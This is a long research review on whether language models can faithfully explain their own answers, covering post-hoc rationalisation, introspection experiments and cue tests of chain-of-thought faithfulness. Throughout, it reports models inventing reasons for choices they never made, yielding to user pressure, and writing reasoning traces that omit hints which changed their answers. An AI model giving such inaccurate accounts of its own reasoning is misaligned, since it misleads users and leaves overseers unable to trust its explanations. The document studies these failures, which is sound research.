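Asking a model to explain its answer sometimes improves the answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 60 graduate economics exam tasks to 38 models and found that requesting an explanation raised the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points. Even without a request, 58% of responses contained an explanation, so writing one may have a larger effect than requesting one.

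Asking a model to explain its answers doesn't reliably make them more consistent. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models what probability various words express. When the models also had to explain their answers, those answers varied less for "very unlikely" but more for "possible". In several trials, one model misread the task and estimated the probability that the prompt was naturally occurring language.

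### When only the account varies

A model can explain the same decision in different ways, because a post-hoc explanation only has to fit the answer already in the conversation. Shkolnikov demonstrated this with a guessing game, telling a model to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run contained exactly the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When later asked which option it had chosen, the model gave answers that were spread across all ten over the different runs.

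Once one of these randomly drawn answers was in the conversation, the models stuck to it about 99% of the time. A model that drew option 3 explained why it had chosen 3, and would have explained 8 if it had drawn 8. In a control condition, the prompt supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it, and the models reported that reason. They could therefore repeat a reason that was already in the text, but when there was none, they wrote one for a randomly drawn choice.

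In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) told models that they had made a choice they hadn't made. Wu asked each of fifteen models to compare two responses and explain its preference, then congratulated it on preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first criticised Response A as unhelpful and repetitive, then, after the false message, praised the same response as focused and clear. That was one case in a hundred. In the main experiment, nine of the fifteen models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

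Some models seem to have caught the error by comparing the false statement with their own written reasons. When the first reply contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting the false statement rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also became significantly easier to fool, though six still rejected it almost every time. Asking "why?" after a one-word answer is therefore riskier than asking after the model has written out its reasons.

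Pressure from the user had a far larger effect than a calm misstatement. When the follow-up message described the model's preference correctly but pressed the model to change it, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. Most of these models had corrected the calm misstatement, so they could find their earlier choice in the conversation, but they still yielded to pressure. Wu's models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones may resist pressure better. Still, two users with opposite suspicions about the same answer could each receive an explanation confirming theirs.

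Training helps to explain why such accounts sound convincing even when they conflict. Developers train chat models partly on judgements, by people or other models, about which of two replies is better. A judge can reward a persuasive reason without knowing what produced the answer, and cannot penalise it for contradicting a reason the model gave in another conversation. Herrewijnen and colleagues attribute the plausibility of self-explanations partly to training for coherent and helpful text, and partly to models' tendency to agree with users.

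Indirect evidence suggests that persuasive reasons do lead to more favourable judgements. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers. Adding a plausible explanation made them about 11 percentage points less likely, on average, to reject correct answers, and lowered their rejection of wrong answers by a similar amount. Text shaped like an explanation but saying nothing specific made the judges slightly stricter, so the content must have mattered. However, most of the shift came from open models, and a developer could choose judges that are harder to sway.

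Some variation is only a matter of vocabulary. A model that cites "net worth" in one run and "overall wealth" in another may mean the same thing. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two tasks. In one, models matched a client to one of 13 financial advisors, using a profile with 18 fields. In the other, they rated how risky a prompt was. Each time, they also ranked the three factors that had most influenced the decision.

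The researchers tried 13 ways of asking for the list. Twelve let the model name factors in its own words and varied details such as numbering, tone and layout. The thirteenth supplied fixed names, either the 18 profile fields or eight risk categories. The researchers compared the formats by positional instability, the fraction of the three positions whose text changes when the model answers the same input again. If a model lists age, income and goals, then income, age and goals, two of the three positions have changed and the instability is 0.67.

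Fixed names reduced average instability from 0.929 to 0.235 on the advisor task and from 0.858 to 0.240 on the risk task, compared with an otherwise matching prompt that allowed free vocabulary. On the advisor task, an average of about 2.8 of the three positions changed with free vocabulary and about 0.7 with fixed names. Much of the drop probably comes from paraphrases no longer counting as changes, but a list also narrows the options and may lead a model to cite factors it wouldn't otherwise have mentioned. With fixed names, any remaining change is in which factors the model cites or how it ranks them. The measure ignores the decision, so some of these changes could have come from runs in which the model recommended a different advisor. A repeatable list also doesn't show that the listed factors influenced the decision, which Pawar and colleagues tested separately.

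### Checking whether the decision moved

One way to separate the two kinds of cause is to repeat the decision many times and see whether it varies enough to explain the conflict. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* for explanations of the form "I would have answered differently if ...". For example, a model might predict that a patient with a blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and explain that it would have predicted low risk at 110. Anyone can check this by changing the number and asking again in a new conversation.

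The study tested seven models on three prediction tasks. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, given age and education; whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, given its floor area and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors; and whether a patient has heart disease, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's answer to every one. These answers gave them the model's decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one answer from those that get the other.

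A model then had to explain each answer by proposing an altered input that would have flipped it. The researchers judged the proposals by two criteria. A proposal is valid if the model really does give the other answer to the altered input. It is minimal if no smaller change would have flipped the answer. To measure the size of a change, they used Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and averages over the features. If $z$ is the original input, $z'$ the proposal and $z_M$ the nearest input that gets the other answer, the excess distance is

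$$\text{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z_M)$$

Suppose a model predicts that a 30-year-old earns less than $50,000, and the smallest change that flips its answer is raising the age to 34 while keeping education the same. Ages in the task run from 17 to 96, a range of 79 years. "If the person were 50" is a valid explanation, but its distance is half of 20/79, or 0.127. The minimal change has a distance of half of 4/79, or 0.025, so the excess distance is about 0.10. "If the person were 32" is a smaller change but invalid, because the model would still give the same answer.

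When the prompt only asked for a change that would flip the answer, the proposed changes were usually valid but much too large. All of the proposals from OpenAI's o3 were valid on all three tasks. But when it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, 46% of its proposals were the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. o3 would classify such a house as expensive, but this reveals almost nothing about how much a house must change before its answer flips.

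When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would flip the model's answer, most proposals failed. The model gave the same answer after the change, contradicting its own explanation. On the income task, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of proposals were both valid and minimal.

An unsteady decision could in principle have caused these failures. If the boundary shifts slightly from run to run, a proposal that aims just past it will sometimes fall short. To test this, the researchers had o3 reword the income prompt in 50 ways and collected the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, under every wording, at a temperature of 1.0 to increase the variation. The answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary. Of the proposals that had originally failed, 91.4% still failed under all 50 variants of the boundary. A shifting decision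 could therefore account for at most 8.6% of the failures, which is a generous estimate because it includes every proposal that succeeded under even one variant. The test covers only one model on the simplest task, but in that case it rules out a shifting decision as the main cause.

The reasoning models picked the nearest of four inputs 98% to 100% of the time, so difficulty with the distance measure doesn't explain their failures either. More likely, the models weren't trying to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found no explicit attempt to do so. The traces often referred to the decision boundary of some external model. Instructing the model to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%. The researchers note that common training methods never reward a model for predicting how it would behave in a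 separate conversation. They leave open whether models could learn to do this, and whether models can observe their own processing at all is a further question.

### Both sides of the hotel review

A developer could investigate the review of the Omni Chicago in a similar way. Suppose the model calls the review deceptive twice, explaining first that the complaints are too vague to be real and then that they are suspiciously detailed. The developer first submits the review 100 times without asking for a reason. If 80 of the labels are "deceptive" and 20 are "genuine", two runs will disagree about 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and conflicting reasons are to be expected when they do. The developer can then reword the prompt, or add a request for an explanation, and see whether the number of "deceptive" labels changes. If the label is unsteady, keeping the prompt fixed and taking the majority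 label over several runs will help.

Here, though, both explanations support the same label, so a change of label can't be the cause. The model may still have reached that label by different routes. In its reasoning trace, it might focus on the missing details in one run and on the three-and-a-half-hour wait in another, so each explanation could be true of its own run. To rule this out, the developer can start every conversation from the same text, containing only the review, the question and the label "deceptive", and repeatedly ask for the reason. Any conflict must then come from how the model explains the decision, because there is only one decision to explain. The developer could also ask "Isn't it too vague?" in some conversations and "Isn't it oddly detailed?" in others to see how far the model just agrees with the user.

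The developer might also supply a list of permitted reasons, such as "tone", "level of detail" and "mentions of the hotel", but here that could hide the contradiction. Vagueness and suspicious detail would both go under "level of detail", so the two explanations would match.

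## Whether a model can report the reasons for its answer

Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that a model can't report the real reason for its answer. If that is right, contradictory self-explanations are to be expected, because nothing ties them to what produced the answer. Otherwise, a model that gives conflicting reasons for one label might still be able to report the real one, if asked in the right way or trained to.

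### Sarkar's argument

Sarkar starts from what researchers usually mean by explaining an AI system's output, which is describing the process behind it. LIME and SHAP count as explanations in this sense because their scores come from running the model itself. The argument that self-explanations don't count goes roughly like this:

1. When a model explains an earlier output, it is simply running again and predicting one token after another.
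2. This new run has no access to the facts about how the earlier output came about. Those facts include the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training, also called weights) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text).
3. A text cannot reflect facts that were unavailable to whatever wrote it.
4. So the self-explanation doesn't reflect how the output came about.

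Sarkar calls it "theoretically impossible" for an explanation to reflect information that the model can't draw on. The explanation could match the real process only by luck. Sarkar also thinks that asking for the answer and the reason in a single prompt doesn't make the reason any better grounded, though it may change the answer.

Sarkar therefore proposes calling these texts "exoplanations", because they are exogenous to the output they seem to explain. The paper's main example of the harm they do is a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case was real. ChatGPT had invented the case, but replied that it was real and could be found in legal databases. The example doesn't quite fit, since the lawyer was asking about the case and not about ChatGPT's reasons, but it shows how readily people accept what a model says about its own output. Sarkar would still let chat models write exoplanations.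 A model could first state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer for the user to weigh.

Chat models generate explanations by next-token prediction, but they generate everything else that way too, including true statements about geography. This fact therefore does little to settle whether a model can report the reasons for its answer, which depends on what information the prediction can draw on.

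### What the network stores

Sarkar's claim about access covers three different things. It is correct for the training data, which the model cannot look up while it runs. The parameters are less clear-cut, because the run that writes the explanation uses the same parameters as the run that wrote the answer, though using them is different from being able to describe them. For the activations, the claim conflicts with how a transformer, the kind of network behind most chat models, processes text:

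1. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, its state, and passes the state through a stack of layers.
2. At each layer, the network computes two more lists from the state, called a key and a value, and stores both. The key is used to find the token later, and the value holds the information to pass on.
3. For each later token, the network computes a query at every layer and compares it with the keys stored at that layer. The better the match, the more of the earlier token's value goes into the later token's state. This step is called attention.
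4. The rest of the layer transforms the result and passes it up. After the last layer, the newest token's state determines the probabilities for the next token.

If $q_t$ is the query for token $t$, and $k_s$ and $v_s$ are the key and value for token $s$, attention adds

$$\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad \alpha_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d}}}$$

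where $d$ is the length of a key. With only two tokens to choose from and match scores of 2 and 0, 88% of the mixture comes from the first token and 12% from the second.

In the hotel example, the label "deceptive" came from the state of the last token before it. When the user asks "why?", the network can still attend to the keys and values for that token and for every word of the review. If the service has deleted them, the network can recompute them from the text, and they will be the same apart from rounding because each token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The run that writes the explanation therefore has access to traces of the activations behind the answer, so Sarkar's claim is too strong.

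These traces are incomplete. The keys and values don't record how much attention each word of the review received, so a later token could at best infer it. A later token can read a key stored at layer 60 only at its own layer 60, which in a 64-layer network leaves few layers for turning the information into words. If the service has dropped the reasoning trace from the conversation, the states computed over it are gone, and the recomputed state before the label will differ from the one that produced the label.

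A model can attend to its stored keys and values, but it may not use them to describe itself. When it gives conflicting reasons after exactly the same text, those keys and values were the same each time.

### Explaining text the model did not write

Suppose the developer types "deceptive" into the model's side of the conversation and then asks why it chose that label. The model didn't choose it, but its explanation can't depend on who wrote the label, because the network computes the same states for a typed word as for one it generated, provided the preceding text is the same. As in Shkolnikov's guessing game, a fluent explanation doesn't show that the model had a reason for choosing the label.

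But the text before the label contains a clue. If the model was about to write "genuine", its states leading up to the label will favour "genuine", and it could in principle notice that the label doesn't match them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models notice such mismatches. Each model read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident.

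The model could have worked this out by rereading the sentence and seeing that "bread" didn't fit. To check, Lindsey used concept injection, which adds a pattern of numbers associated with a concept to the model's activations. When Lindsey injected the pattern for "bread" while Claude Opus 4.1 was reading the sentence, the model became less likely to disown the word. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced reply. So the model relied at least partly on its earlier activations to judge whether it had meant the word.

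But when Claude accepted "bread" as intentional, it also made up a story about why the word had come to mind. The injection influenced its answer about whether it had meant the word, but a user who asked why it said "bread" would still have been given an invented reason.

### Carrying the one

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account of its reasoning with its internal workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out the last digit. If the estimate were between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit were 5, the answer had to be 95. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

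Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own. Nothing in its training text described the parallel paths it uses, so its explanation resembles a textbook's. The same could easily happen with hotel reviews, since people have written plenty about exaggerated complaints and very little about how a network responds to the word "Chicago".

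This is strong evidence that a model can describe a method it didn't use. It doesn't show how often that happens, because it comes from a single task on a now outdated model. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of the network's computation and takes a few hours of human effort even for prompts of tens of words.

### Detecting an injected concept

Concept injection is another way to check a model's reports, because the researchers know what they have put into the activations. In the main experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one. The injected pattern for a word was the model's activations when asked to talk about that word, minus the average for other words. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. If the model mentioned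 the concept first, it might just have noticed that it had started writing about, say, volcanoes.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in only about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the public versions of the Claude models never claimed to notice one. Some true reports therefore do depend on internal states. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

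In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested the stored keys and values directly. They injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether there had been one. The text was the same with or without an injection, so the model could detect it only from the stored keys and values. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could draw on its earlier states, these probabilities were 39.9% and 0.8%.

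The signal was also much clearer inside the network than in its answers. When the researchers converted the states at intermediate layers into word probabilities, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. So a network can hold information about its earlier states without expressing it.

Some of the effect may come from general confusion, because injections also changed the answers to tricky factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. The explanatory document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A user therefore cannot know which prompt will make a particular model answer truthfully.

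Attempts to repeat Lindsey's main experiment on other models have had mixed results. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two of the largest open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%. Neither reported one in control trials without an injection. But they named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of replies, respectively. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Qwen also said yes too often. At one setting with an injection, it claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of replies.

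*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a forum post, reports no successes in 400 trials on one of the same models. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference. The post reports null results at layers 70 to 100, while Lederman and Mahowald got their highest rate for this model at layer 30 and only 4.3% at layer 70. An ability that appears or disappears with the choice of layer is a poor basis for trusting a model's everyday explanations.

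Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the successful detections mean. In Lindsey's design, something unusual happens in every injection trial, so a model could score well just by noticing that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported these as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. This fits with the apple guesses, since a model that notices only that something is odd has to guess what it is.

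Singh and colleagues also show that a model may not need access to its internals to report on them accurately. In an earlier experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before the first layer, and these predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The models could therefore have been picking up patterns in the text. Similarly, a chat model might correctly report that it distrusted a review for its exaggerated complaints by guessing this from the review, as any reader would.

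Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense also requires a model to represent its own states as states, not just react to them. An alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large would be accurate without meeting this standard. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) offers some evidence that models do more than such an alarm. It identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and which position in the text it names. But a developer who wants to fix the hotel classifier doesn't need introspection in the strong sense, only a stated reason that is correct and would have been different if the cause had been different.

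People also misreport the reasons for their choices. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977 in which participants confidently gave reasons that were demonstrably not the causes. Lederman and Mahowald see a resemblance to their own results, in which a model correctly detects that something has happened but makes up what it was.

### Knowing one's own dispositions

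A model can correctly report a reason without describing its activations. To report correctly that the repeated "Chicago" led to the label "deceptive", the model needs only the information that it tends to give this label to reviews that repeat the city's name, and that it would have answered "genuine" without those mentions. Training could have stored this information in the parameters, like any other fact. So even if the explaining run had no access to the earlier activations, Sarkar's conclusion would not follow. Sarkar also notes that people's explanations of their own behaviour rarely mention psychological or neurological mechanisms and still work well enough in everyday life.

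In the earlier experiments on decision boundaries, models mostly failed to predict the smallest change that would flip their own answers, but they had not been trained for the task. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, meaning they trained them further on a narrower set of examples, to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks.

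However, a model could make such predictions by simulating itself. If asked whether its reply to some question would start with a vowel, it could work out the reply internally and check the first letter. This would let it predict its answer without identifying the reasons for it. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another problem. Models with similar training behave similarly, and each model is most similar to itself. They compared models' stated judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. Once they controlled for similarity, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

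Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing whether models can report reasons. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was choosing a condo. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area, and each attribute had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher score,

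$$\text{score}(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, put on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights were 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the condos were otherwise equal. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 would score 72 − 20 = 52 and beat one with values of 0.4 and 0.1, which would score 32 − 4 = 28.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights behind those choices. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, where the earlier choices weren't visible, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The models couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The table gives the correlations between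 the reported weights and those estimated from the choices.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original models, for comparison | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained-in preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained-in preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

For the practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and then tested the models on the other half. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people on this kind of task is about 0.80.

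The last two rows cover 100 new characters for whom the models had no trained-in preferences. Practice helped here too, although it had covered only the invented weights. These correlations are harder to interpret, because common sense probably shapes both a model's choices for an ordinary buyer and its reports of what matters to that buyer.

This is the best evidence against Sarkar's conclusion, since the models gave partly accurate reports of quantities that they could not have guessed. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim to know how the models did it. Learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them, so that they didn't need to introspect when asked. For a user, that would still be better than an invented reason. But a model's usual preferences don't establish why it made a particular choice. A model might correctly report that it usually gives the most weight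 to ceiling height, even if it picked this condo because it was listed first.

### Training models to report their own internals

A model may be able to learn to report a state that it doesn't mention by default. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gave a model an internal pain state that changed its behaviour and remained detectable at the point where its answer formed. With training, the model could name the state without error. Without training, none of the ways of asking that were tested produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a trained adjustment to the activations revealed a considerable ability to detect injections that ordinary prompts missed. They also saw signs that this ability conflicts with the mechanisms models use to refuse requests,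 so ordinary safety training may be suppressing some true reports.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to make checkable statements about causes. In the task closest to everyday explanation, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers then removed the hint, ran the model again and recorded whether the answer changed and, if so, to what. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to predict these results from the question and the hint.

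The trained copy got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. The untrained model almost always denied that the hint mattered, predicting a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half of the answers would change. Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way to explain Qwen, reached 58.1%, which suggests that the copy benefited from its similarity to the model it was explaining.

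In a second task, the researchers replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from a different sentence and asked models to predict how its output would change. For example, if the original sentence was about Paris being the capital of France, activations from a sentence about Rome might change "France" to "Italy". The trained copy predicted the result exactly in 64.0% of cases, Llama in 54.1% and untrained Qwen in 5.0%. This goes beyond knowing one's dispositions, because the prediction is about what a particular part of the network does.

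In a third task, models had to describe what kinds of text activate a given pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. A perfect match with the reference description would score 100. A trained copy of the model scored 76.2 and Qwen scored 70.3. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative, scored 77.0, so a model doesn't have to be describing itself to have this advantage. The advantage seems to come from having similar internal states, which a separate component could share. The task didn't test whether such a component would write better explanations in practice.

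These results depend on having correct answers to train on. A developer could delete the city's name from thousands of hotel reviews, record which labels change, and train the model to predict the changes. The model might then report that "Chicago" had affected its answer. But the developer would first have to suspect the city's name, and neither study shows that the training would carry over to a very different kind of cause. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the copy explains the original model, which stays fixed. Fine-tuning the working classifier itself might shift its decisions, making the recorded changes unreliable. Li and colleagues recommend checking such reports against more rigorous tests whenever the stakes are high.

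## What a faithful explanation is and how faithfulness is tested

Researchers must define what makes an explanation correct before they can check a model's account of its own reasoning. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction".

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this leaves open what a model's reasoning process is and how anyone could compare it with a sentence. A large network performs billions of calculations to label one hotel review, and an explanation short enough to read leaves out nearly all of them. Any method's explanations will diverge from the model on some inputs, so researchers who treat faithfulness as all or nothing can always declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive and propose measuring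 degrees of faithfulness, for a particular model and task or for a group of similar inputs. A method might be faithful enough to use on film reviews but not on trivia questions.

### Why there is no answer key

Faithfulness is hard to measure because researchers have no list of the true reasons for a model's answers. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to write that list wouldn't need explanations. Human annotators can't supply it either, because they can say why they would call a review fake but not why the model did. Comparing the model's reasons with theirs therefore measures plausibility, and a model that accurately described its own silly mistake would score badly.

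Testing whether explanations help people do their work doesn't measure faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with an invented example. In it, a system highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a prediction, but it picks random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

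Researchers can sometimes create the cause of a model's answer, as Plunkett and colleagues did when they trained invented preferences into GPT-4o. The cause of an ordinary answer is not known, so most tests are indirect. Researchers change the input, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with what the explanation implies.

### Planted hints

In a cue test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the design to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which added biasing hints to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) extended the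 test to models that write long reasoning traces. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than traces that mentioned it.

Young ran the test on 12 open reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. For each question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer, picked at random. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed this answer, and another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Other hints presented the answer as part of the question's metadata, as what the automated grader expected, or as the result of unauthorised access to the answer key. The last kind added no text and simply moved the wrong answer to position A. A hint counts as having swayed the model if the answer changed and the new answer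 was the hinted one. The faithfulness rate is

$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{swayed answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all swayed answers}}$$

Suppose a hint sways 30 of 100 answers and the model acknowledges the hint in 21 of those 30 traces. The rate is 70%, because the calculation excludes the 70 answers that the hint didn't sway.

The written hints influenced the models in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the judge, classified 69.7% of these traces as acknowledging the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size did not explain the differences, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

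Young also judged the traces a second way. Software first searched for phrases such as a professor having said something, and counted any match as an acknowledgement. Traces without a match went to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave very different results for some hints.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
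| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor hint. A model can mention the professor in its trace and then argue for the answer as if it had chosen it on its merits. The phrase search counts that mention as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint. The choice of method also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, at 68.3%.

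DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests the score was higher because the newer hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the hosted model may have been updated. Each model also answered each version of a question only once, so some "swayed" answers may have changed to the hinted option by chance. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how faithful a model is in general.

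*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both the trace and the reply for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had given the hinted wrong answer. Only the trace contained one in 55.4% of cases, both did in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B used a hint-related word in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 replies. However, the word lists included everyday words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long trace could easily contain for other reasons, so the true gap between traces and replies may be smaller.

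An explanation that omits a hint may still be accurate in what it includes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that cue tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed a cue test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models could use more compute to answer, they mentioned the hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint can affect the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to look harder for arguments in favour of option B, and those arguments might then produce the answer. The trace would contain real causes of the answer but omit the professor's opinion. It may still be good enough for checking the argument, but someone checking the model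 for bias would need to know about the opinion too.

### When models stop following hints

A cue test produces data only when the hint changes the model's answer. If a hint changes 30% of a model's answers to 500 questions, researchers have 150 traces to examine. If it changes 1%, they have five, and a single trace moves the faithfulness rate by 20 percentage points. Those five are also unlikely to be typical, because a model that rarely follows hints may have followed these only because the questions were unusually hard for it. Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem and expect it to get worse as models improve. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

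The open models that Young tested still followed hints often enough for the test to be useful. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale was the most accurate of the 12, answering 90.9% of questions correctly without a hint. It still gave the hinted wrong answer in 903 of 2,988 runs with a hint, or about 30%, so accuracy alone doesn't make a model resistant to hints. But a developer can train a model to ignore planted hints, which would leave the test with little to measure and make the model's explanations no more faithful.

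### Necessity and sufficiency

Another approach is to test the factors that the model itself cites. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes an early version of this test for chat models. The researchers asked models to list the words they would need to judge whether a text was positive or negative. They then blacked out those words and asked for the judgement again in a new conversation, with "unknown" as an option. If the model could still judge the text, its list was wrong. The results, which come from models that are now old, depended on the model and the type of explanation. On film reviews, these lists were the most faithful type for Mistral, while Llama 2's explanations were more faithful when it rewrote the text to reverse its own judgement.

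Pawar and colleagues replace this pass-or-fail check with two scores for each factor. A factor is necessary if changing it would change the answer, and sufficient if the answer would stay the same with that factor kept and the other changeable information removed. Let $x$ be the input, $M$ the model and $y = M(x)$ its original answer. For a factor $f$, let $x_{-f}$ be the input with only $f$ changed, and $x_{+f}$ the input with $f$ kept and the other factors removed or masked. The scores are

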